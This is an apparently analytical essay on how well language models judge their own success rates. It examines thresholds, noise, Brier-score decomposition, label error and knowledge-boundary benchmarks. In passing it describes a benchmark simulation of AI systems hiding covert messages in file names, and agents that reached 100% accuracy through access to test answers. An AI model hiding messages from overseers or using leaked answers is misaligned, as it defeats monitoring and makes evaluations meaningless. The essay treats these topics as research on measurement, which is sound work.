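De Rizzo also defends the possibility that people's beliefs about their own beliefs are constitutively tied to those beliefs. One reason is that people often find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. A similar tie in a model might help it report what it would answer, but not whether that answer is correct.

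In principle, a model could answer "yes" whenever its success rate is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise, and be right every time. By Williamson's argument, its answers inside the margin would be correct but would not be knowledge. Most tests of self-evaluation would still give the model a perfect score.

The argument does predict errors if a model answers "yes" only when it knows that its success rate is above the threshold. The model would then be underconfident, answering "no" to some questions just above the threshold. Egré (2006), *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, distinguishes safety, which means avoiding false beliefs in similar cases, from robustness, which means tending to have true beliefs in them. A model that always answers "no" never falsely believes that it can answer a question, but it also fails to identify any question it can answer.

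### A noisy estimate and a cutoff

The statistical argument is directly about errors. Suppose a model's estimate of its success rate is c = p + e, where e is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15. The estimate is therefore right on average, and within 0.15 of the success rate about two thirds of the time. The model says "yes" if c is above the threshold t. Its answer is wrong if the noise carries the estimate across the threshold, which happens with probability

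Φ(−|p − t| / 0.15),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At a success rate of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, the noise has to be below −0.1, or two thirds of a standard deviation, so the answer is wrong 25% of the time. The table shows how the error rate changes with the success rate for two thresholds.

| Success rate | Wrong answers, t = 0.5 | Wrong answers, t = 0.25 |
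| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

With a threshold of 0.5, self-evaluation errors peak on questions the model answers correctly about half the time. With a threshold of 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues sometimes used, the errors peak on questions it answers correctly about a quarter of the time. The model then misjudges its knowledge as often on questions it never gets right as on questions it gets right half the time.

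The threshold also affects which questions account for most of the self-evaluation errors. Suppose a model always gets 86% of the questions in a set wrong, and its success rates on the other 14%, the intermediate questions, are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, about 99% of the self-evaluation errors are on intermediate questions. With a threshold of 0.25, only about a third are, although the model and its estimates are the same.

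The noise in this example is equally large at every success rate. The model's estimate is off by 0.12 on average, except near 0 and 1, where the error is smaller if the model can't report a number outside that range. So a graph of the absolute gap between estimate and success rate would be roughly flat, while a graph of the same model's wrong yes-or-no answers would peak sharply near the threshold. Comparing numerical estimates directly with success rates involves no threshold, so the noise gives no reason to expect larger errors at intermediate success rates.

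Unbiased noise doesn't make a model overconfident on average, but estimates that are 0.15 too high would. The model would then be wrong 63% of the time at a success rate of 0.4 but only 5% of the time at 0.6, so most of the errors would be just below the threshold. The same errors would occur if the estimates were unbiased but the model answered "yes" whenever they were above 0.35. This could realistically happen because the question "do you know the answer?" doesn't specify a threshold.

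### Are models' reports coarse or unstable?

How far these arguments apply depends partly on how finely and consistently models judge themselves. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

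Rounding to the nearest 5 would do little harm, since it changes a report by at most 2.5 points. Bunching near the top of the scale is a more serious problem. If a model reports 95 at success rates of both 0.45 and 0.55, it has the coarse disposition that Srinivasan describes, and its belief that its success rate is above a threshold of 0.5 is unsafe. But these reports differ from unbiased noise, because a model that reported 95 for everything would be wrong about every question with a success rate below 0.5, including those it never gets right.

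Some of the coarseness comes from the rating scale. For all six models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. But when Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, reported confidence stayed clustered near the top.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models' decisions instead of their stated confidence. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The model first sees the teammate's record on earlier questions. The best strategy is to answer when its own chance of being right is higher than the teammate's, so with a teammate who is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 0.7.

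Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates, but they were much worse at choosing which questions to delegate. Ackerman compared each decision with whether the model had answered the question correctly in an earlier test, controlling for surface features such as topic and length. Across four question sets and 17 models released from early 2024 to August 2025, the partial correlation was never above 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Newer models generally did better. In many cases, surface features and the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right predicted its decision at least as well as its own earlier performance.

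One right or wrong answer is a crude measure of how likely a model is to succeed, so Ackerman also used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model's probability is spread over the answer options. This gave partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. He concludes that the models' ability to assess themselves is real but "limited in resolution". But the low correlations could have other causes, such as a general reluctance to delegate, which was especially common in OpenAI's models. The correlations also don't show whether bad decisions were more common near the threshold.

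When models chose to answer a question themselves in the game, their answer differed from the one they had given in the earlier test nearly 30% of the time. Ackerman attributes this to the change in context, although nothing in the new context should have led the models to change their answers. This instability makes self-evaluation harder, because a model may be estimating its chances of success in a context where those chances differ from the earlier test.

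Kale and Nadadur (2025) test unstable self-evaluation more directly in *Mirage of Mastery*. They asked four models to write tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models would find difficult but feasible, and then to confirm that the tasks were feasible. They made three altered versions of each task by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions, changing the numbers by about 15% and reordering lists. Each model then judged its own altered tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 46% infeasible, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each.

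Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had mistaken memorised solutions for an ability to reason. But they prompted the models for tasks "just the right side of your feasibility boundary", where noisy estimates should produce the most reversals. If the noise is unbiased, a model would answer "no" half the time for a task exactly at the threshold. The study included only tasks that the models had already called feasible, so if they had misjudged some of these, the share of "no" answers could be higher than half.

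Noise probably isn't the main explanation for the highest figures, however. The published scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 imply that two altered versions of the same task got different verdicts only about 23% of the time, although 79% of the altered versions got a different verdict from the original. If the verdicts were simply noisy, the altered versions should have disagreed with each other more often. (The scores for the other two models don't allow this calculation, because their overall figures don't match the figures for the separate fields.)

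This pattern suggests that something, possibly the wording of the prompts, moved most of the verdicts in the same direction. The researchers described each of the models' original tasks as "a simple task" when asking the models to confirm it. For the altered tasks, they instead told the model that it had a strong understanding of its own boundaries. The alterations may also have made some tasks harder or incoherent, since the researchers checked only 10% of them by hand. They also didn't measure how often the models could solve either version, so the study shows that the verdicts changed but not which ones were wrong.

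Changes in wording don't always affect self-evaluation this much. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on a set of multiple-choice exam questions was about equally well calibrated under several prompt wordings. Within each subject, the 95% confidence intervals for the Brier score and the calibration error overlapped across wordings. Both measures are averages over many questions, so they are weaker evidence about how wording affects individual questions.

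## How can scoring put the errors in the middle?

Researchers often score a model's self-evaluation against a single attempt at the question, or against a label based on a few attempts. With either method, a model whose self-evaluations matched its exact success rate on every question would still seem to do worst on the questions it answers correctly only some of the time.

### The part of the Brier score that no report can reduce

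The Brier score compares a report with the outcome of one attempt. On a question with success rate p, the attempt succeeds with probability p, which adds (1 − c)² to the score, and fails with probability 1 − p, which adds c². If the report doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to give, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The left side expands to c² − 2cp + p, and adding and subtracting p² gives the right side. The first term is the square of the gap. The second is the variance of the outcome, which does not depend on the reported confidence c. It is 0 for questions the model always or never gets right, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5.

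Imagine a perfect reporter, a model whose report always equals its success rate, and a blind reporter, a model that gives the same report for every question. If the blind reporter always reports 0.5, their expected scores are:

| Success rate | Perfect reporter | Blind reporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

A model that reports its exact chance of success on each question gets its highest, or worst, Brier scores on questions it answers correctly about half the time, while a model that always reports 50% confidence gets the same score on every question. A peak in the middle of a graph of Brier score against success rate can therefore be a sign of good self-knowledge.

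Yang and colleagues prove the same result for a whole dataset, where the expected Brier score is the average squared gap plus the average variance. One of their forecasts of the success rate on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, was the outcome of a single sampled answer, 1 or 0. The mean squared error of that forecast estimates the average variance, p(1 − p), and for Qwen3-8B it was 0.054. The mean squared gap of their trained probe was 0.047. If the probe were scored against single answers, its expected Brier score would therefore be about 0.10, and more than half of that would be variance that even a perfect reporter couldn't avoid. For the other two models, the variance would also be about half of the score.

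The formula doesn't apply to P(True), or to any confidence a model states after answering, because that confidence can depend on the answer. A model that gives 0.8 to its right answers and 0.2 to its wrong ones scores 0.04 at every success rate, including 0.5. If it gives every answer to a question the same confidence, it can't score below p(1 − p). P(True) errors can therefore peak at middling success rates because the model can't tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones, which is a real weakness. But the test has little chance to reveal this weakness at success rates near 0 or 1, because nearly all of the model's answers to a question are then right or nearly all are wrong.

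### A ceiling on yes-or-no accuracy

Suppose a model predicts whether it will answer a question correctly, and always makes the same prediction for the same question. If it answers correctly with probability p, a "yes" is right with probability p and a "no" with probability 1 − p, so the best possible accuracy is the larger of the two. That is 90% at success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but only 50% at 0.5.

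Scoring can change where most of the errors seem to be. Suppose a dataset has 400 questions with a success rate of 0.9, 400 with a rate of 0.5 and 200 with a rate of 0.1. A model that judges these rates perfectly, and says "yes" when the rate is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise, will be scored wrong on about 40, 200 and 20 of them, respectively. That puts 77% of the errors on intermediate questions, even though the model never misjudges its success rate.

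AUROC also has a ceiling if every sampled answer counts separately as right or wrong. With equal numbers of questions at success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a model that reports its success rates exactly has an AUROC of 0.86. If all the questions had a success rate of 0.5, its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

Where errors peak depends on what counts as success. Lugoloobi and colleagues distinguish the success rate from several yes-or-no measures, including one that counts a question as answered if at least one of K attempts is correct. With five attempts, a question has an even chance of meeting that standard when the model's success rate on it is 0.13. This kind of success is therefore hardest to predict on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

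### Errors in the labels

Researchers can avoid the ceiling by asking the model whether its success rate is above a threshold and checking its answer against an estimate from many attempts. But that estimate, the fraction correct in n attempts, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate. At a success rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.22 with 5 attempts, 0.09 with 30 and 0.05 with 100. At 0.95, it is 0.04 with 30 attempts.

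With a threshold of 0.5, a question counts as known if more than half of the attempts are correct. If the true success rate is 0.55 and there are 30 attempts, 15 or fewer will be correct about 36% of the time, and the question will then wrongly count as unknown. The table shows how often this happens with other success rates and numbers of attempts.

| True success rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 30 attempts | 100 attempts |
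| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 45% | 41% | 36% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 32% | 18% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The perfect reporter would correctly say "yes" to all of these questions, and the percentages show how often the label would make it look wrong. With a single attempt, this is the same ceiling on accuracy as before. For some questions, a single attempt is weak evidence of the model's success rate. Yang and colleagues found that questions on which one sampled answer was wrong had success rates across the whole range from 0 to 1.

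Label error produces the same kind of peak as a noisy self-estimate near a cutoff, but it comes from noise in the researcher's measurement, not in the model. More attempts per question reduce label error but leave the model's own noise unchanged, so repeating an analysis with 10, 30 and 100 attempts per question would show how much of a peak the labels caused. Excluding questions near the threshold would also reduce label error, but it would remove the questions the hypothesis is about.

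Comparing reports with the measured success rate, without a threshold, mostly avoids this problem. The expected squared difference is (c − p)² + p(1 − p)/n, which is the Brier formula with the variance divided by the number of attempts. At a success rate of 0.5, the extra term is 0.05 with 5 attempts and 0.008 with 30. Subtracting f(1 − f)/(n − 1) from the squared difference, where f is the observed fraction correct, removes this term on average and leaves (c − p)².

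Two attempts per question are enough to estimate the average squared gap over a large dataset. If y₁ and y₂ are the two outcomes, each 1 or 0, the product (c − y₁)(c − y₂) has an expected value of (c − p)². But this product is far too noisy to use on one question, and two attempts are too few to sort questions by difficulty.

### Sorting and scoring with the same answers

Graphing the gap against the success rate requires sorting questions by success rate. If the same answers are used to sort the questions and to measure the gap, a model that reports its chances of success perfectly will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

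Suppose every question in a set has a success rate of 0.5, and a model correctly reports 0.5 for each. If a researcher samples five answers per question, about 19% of the questions will have at most one correct answer by bad luck. The measured success rate in this "hard" group averages 0.17, so the model seems overconfident by 0.33. Another 19% will have at least four correct answers, and the model seems underconfident by 0.33 on those. If the researcher sampled five new answers per question, both groups would average 0.5 and both gaps would disappear.

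The distortion is smaller, but still there, if the questions really do differ in difficulty. When success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, questions with k correct answers out of five have an average success rate of (k + 1)/7. A perfect reporter then gives these results:

| Correct out of 5 | Measured success rate | Average report | Apparent gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | +0.14 |
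| 1 | 0.2 | 0.29 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.43 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.86 | −0.14 |

With 30 answers per question, the largest apparent gap is 0.03. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Sorting the questions with half of the answers and measuring the gap with the other half corrects for it, because luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second.

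The same problem can arise even when researchers only exclude some questions. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring in the task. One check estimates how much the red herring lowers accuracy after excluding tasks that a model rarely solved without it. Some tasks remain because the model got lucky without the red herring, so this estimate is probably somewhat too high. The main comparison by difficulty avoids this problem because it groups tasks by the model's own difficulty rating, given in a separate conversation.

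Bao and colleagues avoid the problem in another way. When they study one model's confidence, they measure each question's difficulty using only the other models' answers. This prevents the model's own lucky or unlucky answers from affecting how the questions are sorted, but it measures how hard each question is for the other models rather than for the one being studied.

Splitting the answers doesn't remove a genuine hard-easy effect, such as the one a blind reporter produces.

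### A test that avoids these problems

The following procedure would show where a model's self-evaluation errors are:

1. Sample many answers to each question, say 200, with the same prompt and temperature, and split them at random into two halves.
2. Ask for the report several times, each time in a fresh conversation without the sampled answers. Keep the individual reports as well as their average, since a model that reports 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half is unreliable even if the average is right.
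3. Sort the questions into groups by their success rate in the first half of the answers.
4. Measure the gap with the second half. For each group, calculate the average gap and the average squared gap, and subtract the sampling error from the latter.
5. Convert the reports to yes or no at several thresholds, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and see whether the peak in wrong answers moves with the threshold.
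6. Put a simulated perfect reporter and a simulated blind reporter through the same steps. The blind one should always report the model's average success rate on the dataset.
7. Count the questions in each group and calculate the group's share of the total error.

With 100 answers to each question in each half, the standard error of a success rate is at most 0.05. A thousand questions would need 200,000 answers, which is feasible for trivia but difficult for tasks that take a model an hour.

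*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) uses a version of the comparison with a perfect reporter. It groups a model's decisions into four sets and simulates each set 300 times to find the calibration error that perfectly calibrated confidence would show by chance. Two sets had errors within the range expected by chance. The model was clearly overconfident on a third set, which had 270 decisions and an error of 0.225 against a chance level of 0.036. The sets aren't based on success rates, but the same simulation would work for sets that were.

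Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) set a precedent for the blind reporter in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They ask language models to predict their own behaviour, including how likely they are to answer a question correctly, and compare each prediction with repeated samples. They then subtract the score of a "dummy predictor" that uses only the model's overall tendencies and, for numerical questions, always gives the average. Without this subtraction, scores can be misleading. If changes to the prompt alter a model's answer only 5% of the time, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time without using any information about individual questions.

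*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models and found that several had worse Brier scores than a blind "calibrated-random" baseline, despite reasonable accuracy. As with P(IK) on LAMBADA, these models may have some self-knowledge but report their confidence on the wrong scale.

### What each pattern would look like

The next table applies both measures to the perfect and blind reporters and to the example curves from the first section for the three candidate patterns. Each cell gives values at success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In the hump row, the model's reports are off by 0.05 at success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and are either 0.1 or 0.9 when the success rate is 0.5.

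| Pattern | Absolute gap | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors mainly in the middle | 0.05, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.09, 0.41, 0.09 |
| Same overconfidence everywhere (c = p + 0.15) | 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.27, 0.10 |
| Overconfidence grows with difficulty (c = 0.6 + 0.4p) | 0.54, 0.30, 0.06 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.09 |
| Perfect reporter | 0, 0, 0 | 0.09, 0.25, 0.09 |
| Blind reporter (c = 0.5) | 0.40, 0, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

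The Brier score peaks in the middle for a model with the hump, for one that is equally overconfident everywhere, and for a perfect reporter. The absolute gap peaks there only for the model with the hump. Signed gaps help to separate the other patterns, because they are positive throughout for the uniformly overconfident model but change from +0.4 to −0.4 for the blind reporter.

Scoring yes-or-no answers at a single threshold can make a model's errors appear to be concentrated in the middle. Suppose a model reports confidence c = 0.6 + 0.4p, where p is its success rate on a question. Its reports are furthest off on questions it never gets right. If the threshold for both c and p is 0.5, the model answers "yes" to everything because c is always above 0.5, and it is wrong about every question with a success rate below 0.5, including those it never gets right. If the threshold is 0.75, it answers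 "yes" only when its success rate is above 0.375, so all its errors are on questions with success rates between 0.375 and 0.75. This could be mistaken for strong evidence that the model mainly misjudges questions it gets right only some of the time.

### Tests with exactly known probabilities

Researchers can remove measurement error by building questions with known probabilities. The life-table test from Michael and colleagues does this with official statistics, and *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does it with simulations of peer review, lending and covert messages between AI systems. In each simulation, hidden facts determine the outcome and a short memo reveals only some of them. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden facts compatible with a memo gives the exact probability of each outcome.

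In the covert-message simulation, a system hides a secret letter at a fixed position in a file name with probability 1/2. All the other letters are random. Suppose we know from the memo only that the secret letter is one of the eight from a to h. If the letter at that position is in this range, the probability that the system hid the secret there is 1/(1 + 8/26), or 0.765, because a letter in the range is certain if it did and has probability 8/26 if it didn't. If the letter is outside the range, the probability is 0.

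Dai and colleagues score a model's report by its KL divergence from the exact probability. This equals the model's expected log loss (the cross-entropy from P(IK) training) minus the loss from reporting the exact probability. The subtraction removes the loss that no report can avoid, as the gap does for the Brier score. KL divergence also penalizes a model that gives the same report for every question. In the peer-review simulation, 24.1% of papers get accepted, so reporting 0.241 for every paper would be perfectly calibrated but would still have a positive KL divergence.

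The exact probabilities also show that ordinary scores can be misleading. When Dai and colleagues used observed outcomes to estimate calibration error within subgroups, even the true probabilities appeared to have error at every sample size they tried. AI agents with access to the test answers could reach 100% accuracy, well above the highest accuracy possible from the memos. When the same agents were scored against the exact probabilities, their average accuracy was below that maximum.

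But the questions in ProbabilityBench are about papers, loans and messages, so it doesn't measure how well models know their own chances of answering correctly. The main results are also averages over each simulation, so they don't show whether the models' reported probabilities are less accurate when the true probability is near one half.

### Repeated reports and repeated attempts

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) collected almost all the data the procedure needs. They tested two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, and a much larger one, GLM-5.2, on computer tasks done by typing commands. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They measured success rates from up to 32 attempts at each task.

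All three models overestimated their success rates. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, the average overestimate was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89 tasks, it was 15, 24 and 41 points. Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate was about 20 points lower on the harder set, so its average estimate must have fallen by about 17. If its estimates (c) had depended on its success rate (p) as c = 0.6 + 0.4p, its overconfidence would have grown by 12 points instead of 3. The smaller increase fits roughly uniform overconfidence better, although differences between two benchmarks may not match differences between tasks within one.

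The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Suvarna and colleagues scored each estimate against individual attempts, so these figures include the unavoidable variance. All three models did worse than blind reporters that always give the model's average success rate, which would have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from its estimates would change the models' scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, almost the same as the blind reporters'. Without more elaborate rescaling, the estimates would therefore be of little use for predicting which tasks a model will solve.

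Suvarna and colleagues give both the success rate and the model's estimate of it for only two individual tasks. On one, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. On the other, it predicted 88% and never succeeded. GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and 88% on the same tasks, and succeeded 29 and 26 times. The largest gap is on a task that the model never solved, but the researchers chose both tasks as illustrations, so they may not be typical. The researchers also plot how many tasks fall at each success rate, but they don't plot how the gap between predicted and actual success varies with that rate.

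*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families all overestimated their chances of success on 1,140 Python tasks. The study compares each model's average prediction with the fraction of tasks it solved, so it can't show which tasks caused the overconfidence. With only one attempt per task, it also can't separate the tasks a model solves sometimes from those it always or never solves.

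### Errors between problems and within them

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, varied how hard a question was by changing the evidence that came with it. For example, a model might see only a patient's history, or the history and an X-ray. They sampled ten answers for each version and compared the model's report with the fraction correct. Before any special training, the report was the probability the model gave to answering now rather than asking for more information.

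Li and colleagues prove that the average squared gap between the report and the success rate has two parts. The first is the error in a problem's average, which is the squared difference between the average report and the average success rate over all the problem's versions. The second is the error within the problem, which is the variance of the gap across those versions. It compares the change in the report with the change in the success rate for every pair of versions, so it is zero if the two always change by the same amount.

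If a problem has two versions, with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and the model reports 0.5 for both, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.16. The reported 0.5 matches the model's average success rate on the problem but doesn't reflect how the evidence changes its chances. A model could do this on every problem and still be perfectly calibrated, so Li and colleagues argue that calibration isn't enough.

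They then trained models to report the measured success rate. In one example, Qwen3.5-9B has to diagnose a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that a biopsy can confirm:

| Evidence | Success rate | Report before training | Report after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and physical exam | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
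| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All of these | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the average squared gap is 0.25, made up of 0.15 from error in the average and 0.10 from error within the problem. After training, the two parts are 0.007 and 0.015. The untrained model's gap is +0.76 at a success rate of 0.2, +0.59 at 0.4 and 0 at 1, so it is more overconfident on harder versions of the problem. But the researchers chose this one example, and with ten answers per version, the standard error at a success rate of 0.4 is 0.15.

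Averages over many questions show a similar problem, with large errors on questions that the model almost never gets right. Some of the questions require a chain of three facts, each in its own paragraph. With only the first two paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate was 0.06, but its average reported confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 after. The untrained model reported more confidence with each added paragraph, although its success rate stayed near zero until it had the last one.

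Across the four models and three datasets, the average squared gap after training was between 0.08 and 0.14. With ten answers per version, sampling error can account for at most 0.025 of this, so most of the error left after training is real. The proof doesn't show whether that error occurs at low, middle or high success rates, because it breaks the error down by problem.

### No published graph of the gap

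A non-exhaustive search of preprints from 2025 onward found no study that plots the gap against the model's own success rate. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for self-consistency, proposes a suitable score. It compares the stated probability of success with the average success over repeated answers to the same question.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, models rated the difficulty of economics tasks from 1 to 10 without solving them. Their ratings identified the very hardest tasks but barely tracked their success rates on the rest. A difficulty rating isn't a probability, so it can't show whether a model is overconfident. But the result suggests that these models could recognise some of the tasks they were likely to fail, and were poor at distinguishing tasks they solved some of the time from tasks they solved reliably.

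## How do knowledge-boundary benchmarks treat questions in the middle?

A knowledge-boundary benchmark tests whether a model can tell the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. Its designers need a rule for sorting questions into these two groups, and questions the model gets right only some of the time don't clearly belong in either. The choice of rule can decide the result if there are many such questions, but hardly matters if there are few.

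### How many questions are in the middle?

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted 81,700 questions by how reliably one model, Google's PaLM 2-S, answered them. Each question asks for a single fact, such as where a person was born. The researchers used ten prompts for each type of question, and each prompt began with four other questions of that type and their answers. With each prompt they took one answer at temperature 0 and sampled 16 at temperature 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question. They then defined four classes:

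| Class | Rule | Share of questions | Accuracy after further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | All 10 answers at temperature 0 are correct | 24% | 98% |
| MaybeKnown | Some of those 10 are correct, but not all | 25% | 68% |
| WeaklyKnown | None of those 10 is correct, but at least one of the 160 sampled answers is | 17% | 14% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 34% | 2% |

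The last column comes from a later step, in which the researchers trained the model on some of these questions and tested it on others sorted the same way.

MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown together make up 42% of the questions, but this overstates the size of the middle. One right answer out of 160 is enough to make a question WeaklyKnown, and even after further training the model got only 14% of these questions right. Most WeaklyKnown questions probably have success rates below 0.2. MaybeKnown is closer to the range of 0.2 to 0.8, so a better estimate of the middle is about a quarter of the questions.

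Much of this variation comes from the prompts. The model's answers aren't sampled randomly at temperature 0, so a question is MaybeKnown only if the answer changes with the examples at the start of the prompt. When the researchers asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, after some sets of examples and Belmopan after others.

Strict marking may also put some questions in the middle. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the official one exactly. They checked 100 answers marked wrong and found that 6 were paraphrases of the right answer and 4 differed from it in how specific they were. A model that always gives the same fact but varies the wording would therefore seem to know it only some of the time.

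The share of MaybeKnown questions also depends heavily on the type of question. Of the questions asking what type of music an artist plays, 45% were MaybeKnown and 3% were HighlyKnown. Of those asking which country something was created in, 14% were MaybeKnown and 71% were HighlyKnown. This may be because an artist can fit several genres, while most works come from one country.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried sorting questions by self-evaluation. They gave the model the correct answer, asked how likely it was to be true, and labelled the question Unknown if this probability, P(True), was below a threshold. When this method and the sampling method labelled a similar share of questions Unknown, the trained model correctly answered many more of the questions labelled Unknown by P(True) than of those labelled Unknown by sampling. P(True) was therefore low for some facts that the model could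 produce. The comparison was preliminary, and it doesn't show whether those facts were mostly MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown.

### Evidence for a smaller middle

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe success rates as highly polarized. They broke 1,500 complex problems into single facts, such as who the UK prime minister is or how to call a function in a programming library, and asked eight models about each fact ten times. They counted a fact as known if the model's most frequent answer was correct. The fraction of correct answers was sharply concentrated at 1 for known facts and skewed towards 0 for unknown facts.

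The choice of facts probably explains some of this. The facts from Wikidata, an online database, were current as of September 2025, and many were too recent for the models to have learned. The coding and mathematics facts came from established benchmarks that were probably in the models' training data. A set that combines very new facts with very familiar ones will have few in between.

The number of attempts also affects how a question is classified. If a model's success rate on a question is 0.01, it has an 80% chance of getting at least one answer right in 160 attempts, but only a 10% chance in ten. With only ten attempts, the model would therefore have gotten many of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues call WeaklyKnown wrong every time. The two studies may disagree less about questions in the middle than their descriptions suggest.

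Feng and colleagues conclude that models "either know a fact with high confidence or are clearly aware they do not". The second half doesn't follow, because they measured how often the models were right but did not test whether the models recognized when they were wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a success rate of 0, regardless of how confident it reports being.

Their rule for known facts can also classify questions in the middle differently even when the measured success rate is the same. For example, if the correct answer is Jefferson and a model answers Jefferson four times, Monroe three times and Adams three times, the fact counts as known. If it answers Jefferson four times, Monroe five times and Adams once, the fact counts as unknown, with the same success rate of 0.4.

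### Estimating the middle from repeated attempts

Researchers can also learn about the middle from how much a model improves when it gets several tries, since extra tries help only on questions it gets right some of the time. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) use this relationship in the other direction, predicting how often at least one of up to ten attempts at a competition mathematics problem will succeed. Their beta-binomial model assumes that each problem has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and that each attempt succeeds independently at that rate.

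A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. When both are below 1, success rates pile up near 0 and 1. In the examples below a and b are equal, so the model always gets half of all single attempts right:

| a and b | Success rates from 0.2 to 0.8 | At least one of ten attempts correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% of questions | 91% of questions |
| 0.5 | 41% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 62% |

A benchmark that reports only accuracy on one attempt can't distinguish these cases. Jiang and colleagues predicted a success rate for each problem from its text, then used the beta-binomial model to correct the average and allow for variation they hadn't predicted from the text. This brought their predictions closer to the measured results.

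One of their problems shows how a mathematics question can end up in the middle. The task is to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one attempt Qwen3-8B found it after 1,478 tokens. In another it miscalculated the remainder when 6,241 is divided by 97, rejected 97 and eventually answered 353. In a third it reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing. Its success rate on this problem therefore depends on arithmetic slips and the token limit, as well as on what it knows.

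These sources don't give a single figure for the share of questions in the middle. About a quarter is a reasonable estimate for the simple factual questions that Gekhman and colleagues used. The share may differ a lot for other kinds of question, since the upper limits calculated earlier for Qwen3-8B ranged from 12% to 76%.

### What the size of the middle does to the errors

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no reports on 1,000 questions, and it misjudges intermediate questions ten times as often as the ones it almost always gets right:

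| Success rate | Questions | Wrong reports | Errors | Share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | 400 | 20% | 80 | 51% |
| Intermediate | 150 | 40% | 60 | 38% |
| Near 1 | 450 | 4% | 18 | 11% |

The intermediate questions have the highest error rate and account for 60 of the 158 errors, but half of the errors are on questions the model almost never gets right. Intermediate questions would have to make up more than 22% of the set to account for most of the errors, assuming the error rates and the relative sizes of the other two groups stayed the same.

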